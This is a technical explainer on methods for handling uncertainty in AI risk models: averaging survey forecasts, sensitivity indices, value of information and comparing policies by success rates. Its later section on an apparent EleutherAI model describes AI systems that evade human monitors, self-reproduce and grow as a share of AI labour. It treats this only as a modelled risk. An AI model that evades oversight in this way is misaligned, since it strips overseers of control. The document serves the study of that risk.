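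The geometric mean of people's direct estimates was ten times that of the products of the probabilities they gave for each step. Bates would probably attribute this gap to people being bad at multiplying probabilities in their heads, but they may be equally bad at giving conditional probabilities, and the survey can't show which error is larger. Changing zeros to 1 percent also explains part of the gap, since it sets a floor for the direct estimates but not for the products.

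Bates called the objection to assuming independence the strongest. Picking each step's answer separately spreads the lowest answers over more of the draws. Ten of the 42 respondents (24 percent) gave at least one answer below 10 percent, for a total of 19 such answers, but at least 37 percent of the draws contain one. The claim that the risk is probably under 3 percent is therefore less secure, because it depends on how many draws have a low step. Bates replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the difficulty of alignment, and estimated that assuming independence might have lowered the result by about half.

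The result is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7 percent. Bates accepted this sensitivity as an important limitation.

The draws are harder to interpret as possible worlds. Suppose one respondent thinks that a coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate. Another thinks that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1 percent risk, or very hard, with a 99 percent risk. Both would write 50 percent in the survey, but only the second thinks we could be in either a safe world or a dangerous one. The spread between respondents measures their disagreement, which could be wide even if each of them thought only one world was possible, or narrow even if they all thought two were.

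An analyst can also split the same overall risk across possible worlds in many ways. A 10 percent risk could be an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent. "We probably live in a low-risk world" fairly describes the last case but not the first.

Bates answered with the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. The average risk of a fire might be 10 percent a year, but the risk is 50 percent if a careless electrician did the wiring and 1 percent otherwise. The owner should rewire or sell in the first case and do very little in the second. This is a good reply when the risk depends on a fact about the world that someone can find out, such as whether the house was wired badly. How hard alignment is may be such a fact, but a forecaster's general optimism isn't.

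### Averaging forecasters and averaging worlds

The choice of the geometric mean drew the most comments. One reader pointed out that 7.6 percent of the draws had a risk above 35 percent. Those draws alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35 percent, or about 2.7 percent, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6 percent even if the risk in every other draw is zero.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its 2023 contest, but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The dispute resumed in the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean. Ted Sanders noted that if the method had allowed answers of zero, a single one would have made the geometric mean zero, regardless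 of the other answers.

Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds in the same discussion. He argued that someone who gives a probability of zero is probably not taking the question seriously, and that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one forecaster in ten says 90 percent, the group's average can't be below 9 percent, however confident the other nine are. His main argument was that the geometric mean of odds has performed best in empirical tests of ways to combine forecasts of complex events. Another advantage is that when new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the group's odds double too, which isn't generally true of an arithmetic mean with fixed weights.

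These are reasons for using the geometric mean to combine people's overall forecasts. Each forecaster has already averaged over the worlds they consider possible, so we only have to decide how much to trust each forecaster. If the forecasters share most of their evidence, a confident minority may know something the others don't or may be overconfident, and past performance is a reasonable guide to which is more common. Past performance is much less informative about an analyst's own uncertainty over two worlds, where the probabilities of the worlds already determine the answer.

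Each draw in the essay mixes answers from several people, so it is neither an overall forecast nor one of an analyst's worlds. Sevilla criticized the essay for assuming independence at every step. He would have calculated each respondent's total risk first and then taken the geometric mean of the odds. The survey gives 2.3 percent by that method, or 23.2 percent from the direct estimates. The tests of forecasting methods don't show which set of forecasts to use.

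Bates eventually described the preference for the geometric mean as weak and withdrew a footnote about scoring rules that had seemed to support it. The more important point, in both the essay and the replies, was that any single average hides the distribution. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but trousers with 1.97 legs would fit almost nobody. Trousers are useless if the number of legs is even slightly wrong, whereas expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so the mean is the right number for a single decision even if no world has exactly that risk.

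### What carries over from the Fermi paradox

The essay took its title and its sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that plausible estimates imply many civilisations in our galaxy, yet nobody has seen any. The estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the star formation rate by factors such as the share of planets on which life arises. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that several of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a substantial chance that ours is the only one.

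Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to contain 10,000 other civilisations or none. The mean is 5,000, but there is a 50 percent chance that the galaxy is empty, so seeing nobody isn't very surprising. It is a mistake to infer from a large mean that an empty galaxy is unlikely.

Multiplying several uncertain factors produces many low results and a few very high ones in Carlsmith's model of AI risk, as it does in the Drake equation, although Carlsmith's factors vary much less. The change in the final answer doesn't carry over, because the two models are used to answer different questions. The Drake equation gives a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely that number is to be zero, which depends on the share of draws at the low end. Carlsmith's model gives a probability of catastrophe in each draw, and the question is how likely a catastrophe is when averaged over all the draws.

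The Fermi calculation even uses an arithmetic mean of probabilities in its last step. In the example, the probability of an empty galaxy is 100 percent in one case and 0 percent in the other, which average to 50 percent. The equivalent step for AI risk averages the probabilities of catastrophe and gives 9.6 percent. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Sanders accepted the solution to the paradox but doubted that probabilities could be "dissolved" in the same way. After rereading the essay, he found its approach more reasonable as a way of combining survey answers and agreed with Sevilla that independence was the bigger problem.

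### Keeping the experts' disagreement in the model

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that displays this disagreement without treating it as a reduction in risk. It runs in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams of linked variables. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or choose those of Carlsmith or one of the researchers who reviewed his report. The median of the reviewers' total risks is 9.15 percent, but the totals vary enormously.

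For each step, the program fits a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a normal curve. It then draws a probability from each of the six distributions and multiplies them. Repeating this gives a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the probabilities that different experts might give. When the program starts from the reviewers' median answers, about 10 percent of this distribution is above a risk of 17 percent, and about 5 percent is above 27 percent. These shares describe imaginary reviewers, because the program draws the probability for each step independently.

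The MTAIR researchers also tested what happens when the spread increases. With Carlsmith's own numbers as the medians and no spread, the risk is 5 percent. As the spread grows, the median risk falls to about 0.75 percent, while the mean falls only slightly, and only because the program holds each step's median constant instead of its mean.

The researchers then considered the opposite structure, in which humanity survives only if several things all go right. In this structure, greater uncertainty raises the median risk. If survival requires six successes, each with a probability equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent, the mean risk is 95.3 percent and the median is 98.0 percent. If each probability were fixed at 60 percent, both would be 95.3 percent. Uncertainty can't make the world safer or more dangerous depending on how the risk is described, so the researchers concluded that the apparent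 change in risk was an illusion. They recommend using the mean of the second-order distribution for decisions.

Users can also combine the chain with estimates based on how similar past predictions turned out, and choose the weight of each. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights. The choice of weights could easily matter more than the spread between reviewers, because all the reviewers answered questions about the same chain.

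### When the spread matters to a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution costing 5 would prevent it. In the example with risks of 0.1 and 20 percent, the expected loss without the precaution is about 10, so the precaution is worth buying. A decision-maker who used the geometric mean of the odds would expect a loss of only 1.6 and wrongly refuse it. The distribution is valuable when someone can find out which of the two risks is the true one.

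If a study could first reveal which world is real, the decision-maker would buy the precaution only in the dangerous world. The average cost would be half of 5 plus half of 0.1, or 2.55 units, so the study would be worth up to 2.45 units. This saving is called the value of information. If the risk were 10 percent in both worlds, the study would be worth nothing. Bates similarly concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, particularly by studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

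The spread also matters when a policy can adapt over time. Suppose the two risks are yearly and stay constant. The chance of getting through ten years is 99 percent in the safer world and 11 percent in the more dangerous one, for an average of 55 percent. Compounding the mean risk of 10 percent for ten years would give only 35 percent. After ten quiet years, the probability of being in the safer world rises to 90 percent, and the risk for the next year falls to about 2 percent. Relaxing an expensive policy would then make sense, but it wouldn't if the risk were known to be 10 percent every year. With AI, quiet years are weaker evidence, because the systems keep getting more capable.

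Even a fixed policy may work better in some worlds than in others. A safety programme that halves the odds of catastrophe lowers a 50 percent risk to 33 percent, a reduction of 17 percentage points. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 1 or 99 percent, the mean is still 50 percent, but the programme lowers it by only about 0.7 points on average. Averaging the risks before applying the programme would therefore overstate its effect more than twentyfold. The analyst should still use an arithmetic mean, but should first calculate the risk with the programme in each world and then average the results.

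Some decision-makers are also averse to ambiguity and prefer a known risk of 10 percent to an unknown one that averages 10 percent. The most cautious rule is to plan for the worst plausible world, where the risk is 20 percent. A milder rule gives that world a weight of 70 percent instead of 50, for a risk of about 14 percent. Critics object that ambiguity aversion can lead people to abandon their own plans as they learn more, or even to avoid free information. Whether or not it is reasonable, ambiguity aversion raises the figure above the arithmetic mean, so it can't justify using 1.6 percent.

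## Finding the parameters that decide the outcome

Negotiators who know that an agreement has a 72 percent chance of success may still wonder whether to study the cheater's catch-up time or the inspectors' speed. Sensitivity analysis ranks parameters by how much they affect the result. The common measures define this effect in different ways, so their rankings can differ.

### Changing one parameter at a time

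In the simplest method, the analyst moves one parameter from the low end of its range to the high end while keeping every other parameter at its best guess. A tornado chart shows the resulting change in the output as a horizontal bar for each parameter, with the longest bar at the top, so the stack narrows like a tornado. The chart shows how far the best-guess result would move if a single input were wrong.

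In the response-window example, the other country has four months to spare when C and D are at their medians. Moving D from 3.2 to 20 months changes this margin from +8.8 to −8 months, so D's bar is 16.8 months long. Moving C from 6 to 24 months changes the margin from −2 to +16 months, so C's bar is longer, at 18 months. If the chart shows the ratio of C to D on a log scale instead, D has the longer bar, because its range covers a factor of 6.25 and C's covers a factor of 4.

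A tornado chart can be badly misleading when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the smaller of the efficiency and capability ratios to exceed one. The published ranges give these results:

| Input changed | Smaller ratio at the low end | Smaller ratio at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.49 | 2.35 |
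| Research input growth | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Any of the other four | 1.07 | 1.07 |

Four of the six bars in the tornado chart have zero length. The capability ratio is 3.45 with the best guesses. It drops to 1.37 if the tail index is at its lowest, or to 1.35 if the substitution elasticity is zero, but both values are above the efficiency ratio of 1.07, so the smaller of the two ratios stays at 1.07. If both inputs are at their lowest, the capability ratio is 0.54 and there is no explosion. The capability ratio is below one in about 15 percent of the full simulation's draws, which the tornado chart can't show because it varies one input at a time.

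The chart is still worth making because it needs only two runs per parameter plus the best-guess run. A bar that points the wrong way is often the first sign of a programming error.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices use the whole ensemble. To find how much of the uncertainty comes from D alone, the analyst fixes D at one value, averages the output over all values of C, and repeats this for other values of D. The variance of these averages is the part that D explains. Dividing by the output's total variance gives the first-order index:

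S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, X_i is the parameter, and E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i is known and everything else varies. If the analyst can measure only one parameter and wants to reduce the variance as much as possible, the best choice is the one with the highest first-order index.

The variance of the logarithmic margin, ln C − ln D, is 0.487, of which D contributes 0.310 (64 percent) and C contributes 0.177 (36 percent). These shares add up to 100 percent because changing D has the same effect on the margin whatever the value of C. The shares also add up to 100 percent when the margin is measured in months, as C − D, but D's share falls to 49 percent and C's rises to 51, because C's long upper tail adds more variance in months than in logarithms.

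The total index includes the parameter's interactions:

T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y)

X_~i stands for all the parameters except X_i, so the total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other parameters. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) uses the first-order index to choose which parameters to study and the total index to choose which to fix. A parameter with a total index near zero can be fixed at a single value without affecting the results. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing a parameter, because it may still matter in combination with others.

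Both formulas assume independent parameters. If C and D are correlated, the variance no longer divides neatly between them.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the output is whether the agreement succeeds, its variance is p(1 − p), or 0.202. Papaioannou and Straub's formulas give a first-order index of 0.42 for D and 0.22 for C. The remaining 0.36 comes from interaction, which was absent for the logarithmic margin. For example, cutting D from 15 to 10 months makes the agreement succeed if the cheater needs 12 months to catch up, but makes no difference if the cheater needs 8 or 20.

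The total indices are 0.78 for D and 0.58 for C. They add up to more than one because each includes the 0.36 from the interaction between D and C. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the gap between a parameter's total and first-order indices as its interaction with the other parameters.

The analyst can see much of this without running the model again, by sorting the draws by one parameter and finding the success rate in each fifth:

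| Fifth of the draws | Sorted by D, shortest first | Sorted by C, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 96% |
| Second | 95% | 87% |
| Third | 83% | 77% |
| Fourth | 60% | 63% |
| Last | 23% | 38% |

Dividing the variance of the five rates for D by 0.202 gives 0.39. This is slightly below the exact index of 0.42 because the calculation ignores differences within each fifth.

Interactions become more important as the outcome becomes rarer. If the median of D were 1.4 months instead of 8, with the same spread on the log scale, the agreement would fail in only about one draw in 1,000. The first-order indices would be 0.11 for D and 0.02 for C, but the total indices would be 0.98 and 0.89. Failure would usually require both an unusually slow response and an unusually fast cheater, so knowing only one of the times would rarely be enough to predict a failure. Low first-order indices in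 a model of a rare catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the parameters don't matter.

A pick-freeze design estimates the indices more accurately than sorting. It runs the model in pairs that share the value of D but have different values of C. Across many pairs, the covariance between the two outcomes equals the variance that D explains. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), estimating all the first-order and total indices for p parameters takes N(p + 2) runs, where N is the number of draws, so ten parameters and 10,000 draws would take 120,000 runs.

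For rare failures, *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that this design often converges too slowly to be practical. Analysts can instead compare each parameter's distribution among the failed draws with its original distribution. If delays over 15 months make up 12 percent of all draws but 60 percent of the failures, failure is five times as likely with such a delay as it is on average. This comparison gives the first-order indices from a single ensemble, but the total indices remain difficult to estimate when there are many parameters.

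### What decides a software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli calculated first-order indices for whether an explosion occurs, which it does in 49 percent of the draws:

| Input learned | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.11 |
| Tail index | 0.02 |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.02 |
| Software share | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 |
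| All except efficiency growth, jointly | 0.24 |

Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other five, and removing it would require learning all six. The total index for efficiency growth is therefore 0.45 + 0.31 = 0.76. The individual indices of the other five sum to 0.16, so interactions among them account for the other 0.08 of their joint 0.24.

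In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, 0 percent end in an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The input ranges explain both figures. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows by less than 0.66 log points a year, and research input nearly always grows faster than that. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows by at least 1.29 log points a year, which is above the maximum growth in research input, 1.15. The efficiency condition therefore always holds in that fifth, and the 85 percent is the share of its draws that meet the capability condition.

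These results depend on the ranges as well as the model. The range for time-horizon growth covers only METR's trend since 2023. METR's longer trend, from 2019 to 2025, has a doubling time of 196 days, or 1.29 log points a year, which is below the range's lower end of 1.57. Including this slower trend would raise the index for time-horizon growth, but probably not by much, since even the tail index, which is much more uncertain, scores only 0.02. The index for efficiency growth may also be too low, because its distribution leaves out the large differences between the four published estimates.

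In the response-window example, if an overconfident expert gives a range of 5 to 12.8 months for D, the median is still 8 months, but D's share of the variance in the logarithmic margin falls from 64 to 31 percent. C now looks like the parameter to study, even though there is no new evidence about the inspectors. Every measure in this section depends on the chosen ranges in this way, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with wider ranges before dismissing a parameter.

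### Borgonovo's delta and the cyber-misuse models

Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty when a few enormous values dominate it, as they can in estimates of yearly cyber losses. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead. The analyst fixes a parameter at one value, plots the output's probability density, and measures the area between this curve and the original one. Delta is half the average of that area over all the parameter's values, which *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) writes in an equivalent form to:

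δ_i = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | X_i)| dy]

Delta is 0 if the output is independent of the parameter and can't exceed 1. It measures how much learning the parameter's value would change the output's distribution, including its tail. For the ratio of C to D, delta is about 0.38 for D and 0.24 for C. Taking the logarithm of the ratio would change the Sobol indices but not the deltas. The deltas for individual parameters don't have to add up to 1.

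A yes-or-no outcome has no density curve, but *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the definition of delta to such outcomes. Here, delta is how far, on average, learning the parameter's value would move the success rate up or down. In the response-window example, this is about 25 percentage points for D and 17 for C.

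Delta and Sobol usually rank inputs similarly, but in one model from *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), switching from Sobol to delta moved a different input into second place.

Murray and colleagues calculated deltas for the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per attack in their nine cyber models. At all three levels of AI capability, no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total losses. They concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty, but the first finding doesn't establish this, because one factor could matter twice as much as another without being sufficient by itself. Still, better data on the number of attackers alone, for example, would leave a lot of uncertainty about losses.

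They used a different measure, the Shapley value, to find which factors cause the increase in expected losses when attackers have AI. Because the model multiplies the factors, each one's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio by which it increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled the damage per attack and changed nothing else, damage would account for two thirds of the increase. The largest contributor varied across the nine models, but it was never attempts per attacker. A factor can cause most of an increase but contribute little to the uncertainty if experts are confident about how much AI changes it.

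### The value of information

Someone who has to make a decision needs to know whether learning a parameter could change it. For a single parameter, the analyst calculates the value of information as in the earlier example of two possible worlds, but with payoffs instead of costs:

value of information = E[max E(payoff | X_i)] − max E(payoff)

Each "max" means choosing the option with the highest expected payoff, knowing the parameter's value in the first term and not knowing it in the second. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) credits Felli and Hazen, who worked on medical decisions, with first using this quantity as a sensitivity measure.

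Suppose that in the response-window example, signing the agreement yields +1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, and refusing yields 0. With a success rate of 72 percent, signing yields 0.72 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.16 on average, so the government should sign. If it knew in advance whether the agreement would succeed, it would sign only in the 72 percent of cases where it would, for an average of 0.72. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, the most that any study could be worth.

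Studying only one parameter is worth less. Signing is better than refusing when the chance of success is above two thirds. A government that learned only D would refuse to sign if D was longer than about 10 months, and its average payoff would be 0.47, so learning D is worth 0.31. The table of fifths gives nearly the same answer, because signing only in the three fifths with the shortest D yields 0.46. Learning only C is worth 0.20.

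If half the variance in D's logarithm comes from chance, which no study can remove, learning every parameter exactly is worth only 0.33 instead of 0.56. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, find a similar gap when choosing between three systems that protect against a random load, such as a flood. Knowing everything would be worth €2.3 million, but knowing everything except the future load would be worth only €0.92 million.

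A parameter can have a high Sobol index and no value of information. Suppose refusing to sign starts an immediate race with a payoff of −3. Signing is then better even if the agreement fails, so the government should sign regardless of what it learns. Learning D therefore has no value, even though D still has a first-order index of 0.42 for whether the agreement succeeds.

In Straub and colleagues' example, the three protection systems differ in strength and price:

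| System | Price, € million | Expected losses, € million | Total, € million | Value of knowing its strength, € |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 | 459,000 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 | 81,000 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 | 0 |

System 2 is the best choice with current knowledge, but the strength of system 1 is the most valuable thing to learn, because system 1 is the cheapest and might be strong enough to justify buying it. The strength of system 3 is just as uncertain, with the same standard deviation. But system 3 costs €17 million even if it prevents every loss, which is more than the expected total cost of system 2, so it can't be the best choice however strong it is.

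Straub and colleagues also show that a Sobol index measures the value of information when the decision is to choose a number and the penalty is proportional to the squared error. A parameter's first-order index then equals the value of learning that parameter divided by the value of learning everything. The Brier score, which is used to judge forecasts, is a penalty of this kind. Forecasting a 49 percent chance of an explosion in every draw of Tadepalli's model gives an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and knowing the rate of efficiency growth would reduce it to 0.14.

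Tadepalli concludes that better measures of efficiency growth have the highest value of information for assessing whether an explosion is plausible. That is right for a forecaster, but for a regulator deciding whether to cap efficiency growth, the value also depends on the cap's drawbacks and on how harmful an explosion would be. A regulator that can't impose a cap and has no other decision that depends on the answer would gain nothing from the measurement.

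## Comparing policies by their success rates

A regulator choosing among several policies can run the model once under each and compare the success rates. The comparison depends first on how the regulator defines success: whose outcome matters, by what date, and against what threshold.

### Defining success

In Gan's model of two rival countries, the same policy can lower or raise the probability of catastrophe, depending on which country's AI systems are counted. Suppose the leading country caps its monthly risk of causing a catastrophe. Whenever it would exceed the cap, it slows development just enough to stay at the cap and moves the freed compute into safety research. Gan finds that this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if only the leader's AI systems are counted, but raises it from 80 to 97 percent if both countries' systems are counted and the follower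 keeps racing.

The ceiling causes most of its delay late in development, when AI systems are most dangerous. The leader spends extra months at that stage while the follower nearly catches up, with equally dangerous systems and less safety knowledge. Catastrophes that start in the follower's programme account for 13 percentage points of the total in the race and 47 under the ceiling. Making researchers use AI models that are several months old has a similar but smaller effect. Fixed limits on the share of compute used for capability research spread the delay over the whole period and do better.

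| Leader's policy | Follower's shortest catch-up time | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 0 months | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 0 months | 67% | 67% |
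| Older models for research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

The pause is best if the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, and the 0.85 percent limit is best if the danger continues until both finish. Both policies leave the leader with no time to respond at some point, so if success also requires the follower to stay at least three months behind, the 5 percent limit is the best policy in the table under either assumption about when the danger ends.

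Whether a policy counts as a success also depends on the date at which it is judged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a single AI laboratory that first devotes all its compute to safety research and then repeats its original development path. Hardware has grown in the meantime, so the repeat needs a smaller share of it. In one version of this policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. If customers must keep at least 80 percent of the value, the policy therefore fails when measured over two years but passes when measured over five.

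Policies with similar median outcomes can have very different chances of crossing a threshold. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 teams' simulations of ways to reopen workplaces during the Covid pandemic in an imaginary US county of 100,000 people. Staying closed for six months and reopening two weeks after the peak gave similar median peaks in hospital admissions. But the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11 percent with the closure and 34 percent with the reopening. Ranking the four options by days of closure instead of health reversed their order. The teams at first disagreed about how many days a full closure lasted because they counted from different dates.

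A yes-or-no condition also treats a response a week too late the same as one two years too late. If partial success matters, the analyst can give each outcome a payoff or report the success rate at several thresholds. In the response-window example, the agreement succeeds in 72 percent of draws, but the response comes with at least a third of the catch-up time left in only 50 percent. McPhail calls measures that compare performance with a threshold "satisficing" metrics and notes that using another kind of metric can change which option ranks first.

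### Using the same draws for every policy

If better inspections shortened D, the time for detection and response, by a quarter, the success rate in the response-window example would rise from 72 to 84 percent. The simplest way to estimate this gain is to draw each set of values for C and D once and run the model on it twice, with and without the policy. If each policy gets its own random draws, one may look better only because its draws happened to include slower cheaters.

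Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Common Random Numbers*, explain the benefit with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the results under the two policies, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their variances are 0.135 with the policy and 0.202 without it. Separate draws make the covariance zero, so the difference has a variance of 0.337 per pair of runs, and 10,000 pairs give an error of 0.58 percentage points. With shared draws, the covariance is 0.115 because a draw with a slow cheater tends to succeed under both policies. The variance of the difference falls to 0.106 and the error to 0.33 points. Separate draws would need about 32,000 runs of each policy to get the same error.

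Shared draws help most when the policies are similar. Shortening D by 20 percent gives a success rate of 82 percent, about 2.4 points lower than shortening it by 25 percent. With 1,000 separate draws for each policy, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the worse policy comes out ahead in about one comparison in twelve. With shared draws, the worse policy never comes out ahead, because the larger cut succeeds whenever the smaller one does.

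Models with chance events during the run need more care, because many programs take all their random numbers from one stream, in order. If a policy adds an inspection in March, the inspection uses the number that would otherwise have decided whether a chip shipment arrived in April, and every later event gets a different number too. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* describes this problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection shifts the random numbers for everything that follows. Calculating each event's random number from a label, such as "chip shipment, April, draw 512", fixes this because the number stays the same whatever else the policy changes.

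### Draws that the policy rescues

With shared draws, the analyst can sort the ensemble by the policy's effect in each draw. The typical times in the table are geometric means.

| Group | Share of draws | Typical C | Typical D without the policy | Typical D with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with or without the policy | 72% | 13.5 months | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Success only with the policy | 12% | 9.9 months | 11.3 months | 8.5 months |
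| Failure with or without the policy | 16% | 8.2 months | 15.7 months | 11.8 months |

The share of draws that succeed without better inspections shows how often the government would pay for them unnecessarily. If many of those draws succeed with only a few days to spare, the policy might still be worth having as insurance against errors in the model.

Under this definition of success, the policy's whole benefit comes from the rescued draws, in which the response would otherwise have come too late by up to a third of the catch-up time. With the earlier payoffs of +1 for an agreement that succeeds and −2 for one that fails, each rescue is worth 3, so the policy is worth up to 0.12 × 3 = 0.36.

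In the typical draw that fails either way, the response still comes 3.6 months late, and D would have to fall by almost half for it to come in time. Slowing the cheater down with a further policy, such as controls on chips, may be easier than making the inspectors that much faster.

Some policies also turn successes into failures. Faster inspections can't do this in the example, but a policy that raised the success rate by 12 points might change 20 percent of draws from failures to successes and 8 percent from successes to failures. A policymaker would want to know what those 8 percent have in common, and perhaps whether a small change to the policy would prevent those failures.

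### EleutherAI's model of control over AI

In August 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a model of whether people can keep control as AI takes over the work of building AI. The model divides AI labour into a cooperative pool, which tends to produce systems that support human oversight, and a competing uncooperative pool, which tends to produce systems that evade it. Success means the uncooperative pool ends up below 10 percent of all AI labour.

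The uncooperative pool grows through leakage, when people or cooperative AI systems accidentally build uncooperative ones, and by reproducing itself. Developers find and fix part of this growth. The pool's share of AI labour moves towards its share of new production:

share of new production = (1 − fraction fixed) × (leakage + self-reproduction) / total production

With EleutherAI's central values, 5 percent of AI labour is uncooperative today, 6.2 percent of other work leaks, and fixes remove 28 percent of the growth. People still contribute five times as much as AI does, and about 5 percent of new production is uncooperative, so the pool's share is stable. Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative share of new production is about 8 percent, because self-reproduction counts for more. As the pool's share rises in response, uncooperative systems put more work into evading the monitors,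 and fixes remove less. The pool's share settles at about 25 percent, where fixes remove only about 19 percent of the growth.

For the ensemble, the researchers drew seven parameters independently:

| Parameter | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | 0.006–0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22–0.95 in 18% |
| Leakage from human work | 0.062 | 0.045–0.085 |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | 0.73–5.48 |
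| Self-reproduction, relative to cooperative AI | 1 | 0.85–1.35 |
| Misbehaviour that monitoring covers today | 50% | 30–90% |
| Misbehaviour that monitoring covers in the long run | 50% | 5–95% |
| AI's productivity at monitoring, relative to people | 1 | 0.33–3 |

They discarded draws in which coverage would now be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. The uncooperative share ended below 10 percent in 35 percent of the remaining draws. Their main chart, based on 260 draws, has one band for trajectories that end below 10 percent and another for those that end above it. Each band contains the middle 85 percent of its group, so the bands show how much trajectories with the same outcome vary, but a reader can't use them to judge how probable either outcome is.

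EleutherAI calls the 10 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. About 12 percent of the unsuccessful draws settle between 10 and 20 percent, so a 20 percent threshold would raise the success rate from 35 to about 43 percent.

The researchers also looked for single changes that would bring the central trajectory below the line:

- leakage from cooperative AI at about half the central estimate, or below 0.03
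- self-reproduction below 0.7
- about three times as much monitoring, or monitoring that proves three times as effective
- fixes about six times as fast

The first two would mostly be good luck, but developers could choose to increase monitoring or speed up fixes. Faster fixes can't bring the share below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found. If the threshold were 5 percent, that policy would fail however fast the fixes were. Reducing the leakage from human work doesn't help in the long run, because human work becomes a negligible part of the total.

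These are one-at-a-time changes, so they don't show how often a policy would succeed across the ensemble. Tripling monitoring prevents failure in the central trajectory, but it might do the same for most of the 65 percent of draws that fail, or only for the mildest of them. Rerunning the same draws with tripled monitoring would show how many, and would probably be the most useful addition to the model.

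The 35 percent seems to depend heavily on the range chosen for leakage. Before the researchers discarded any draws, about 37 percent had leakage below 0.03, the level that would rescue the central trajectory. If the range started at 0.02 instead of 0.006, only 14 percent would fall below that level.

EleutherAI lists limitations that make the model too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. The model treats all the misbehaviour that developers observe today as self-reproducing, although little of it is. If a tenth of it were, the uncooperative pool would end at around 1.5 percent. But allowing leakage and self-reproduction to fluctuate over time lowers the success rate from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. The researchers consider the model unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large, so they count anything above the line as failure instead of predicting what happens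 next.

### Treating the policy's effect as certain

A policy's effect is uncertain too, but it is easy to enter it as a fixed improvement while giving every other parameter a distribution. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a study of Ebola, argues for assessing uncertainty about how the disease spreads together with uncertainty about how well the interventions work.

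In the response-window example, suppose a second policy would install sensors in data centres and shorten D by 40 percent. If it works as planned, its success rate is 91 percent, compared with 84 percent for the inspections. But if there is an even chance that the other country blocks the sensors and D stays the same, its success rate is the average of 91 and 72, or 81 percent, and the inspections are better.

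Better inspections may also help least with the violations that take longest to detect and answer, where help is most needed. If they don't help with violations that would take more than a year, the policy changes 7 percent of draws from failure to success instead of 12 percent, and the success rate is 79 percent. Applying the same percentage reduction to every draw excludes this possibility, because it gives the best-hidden programmes the largest reductions in months.

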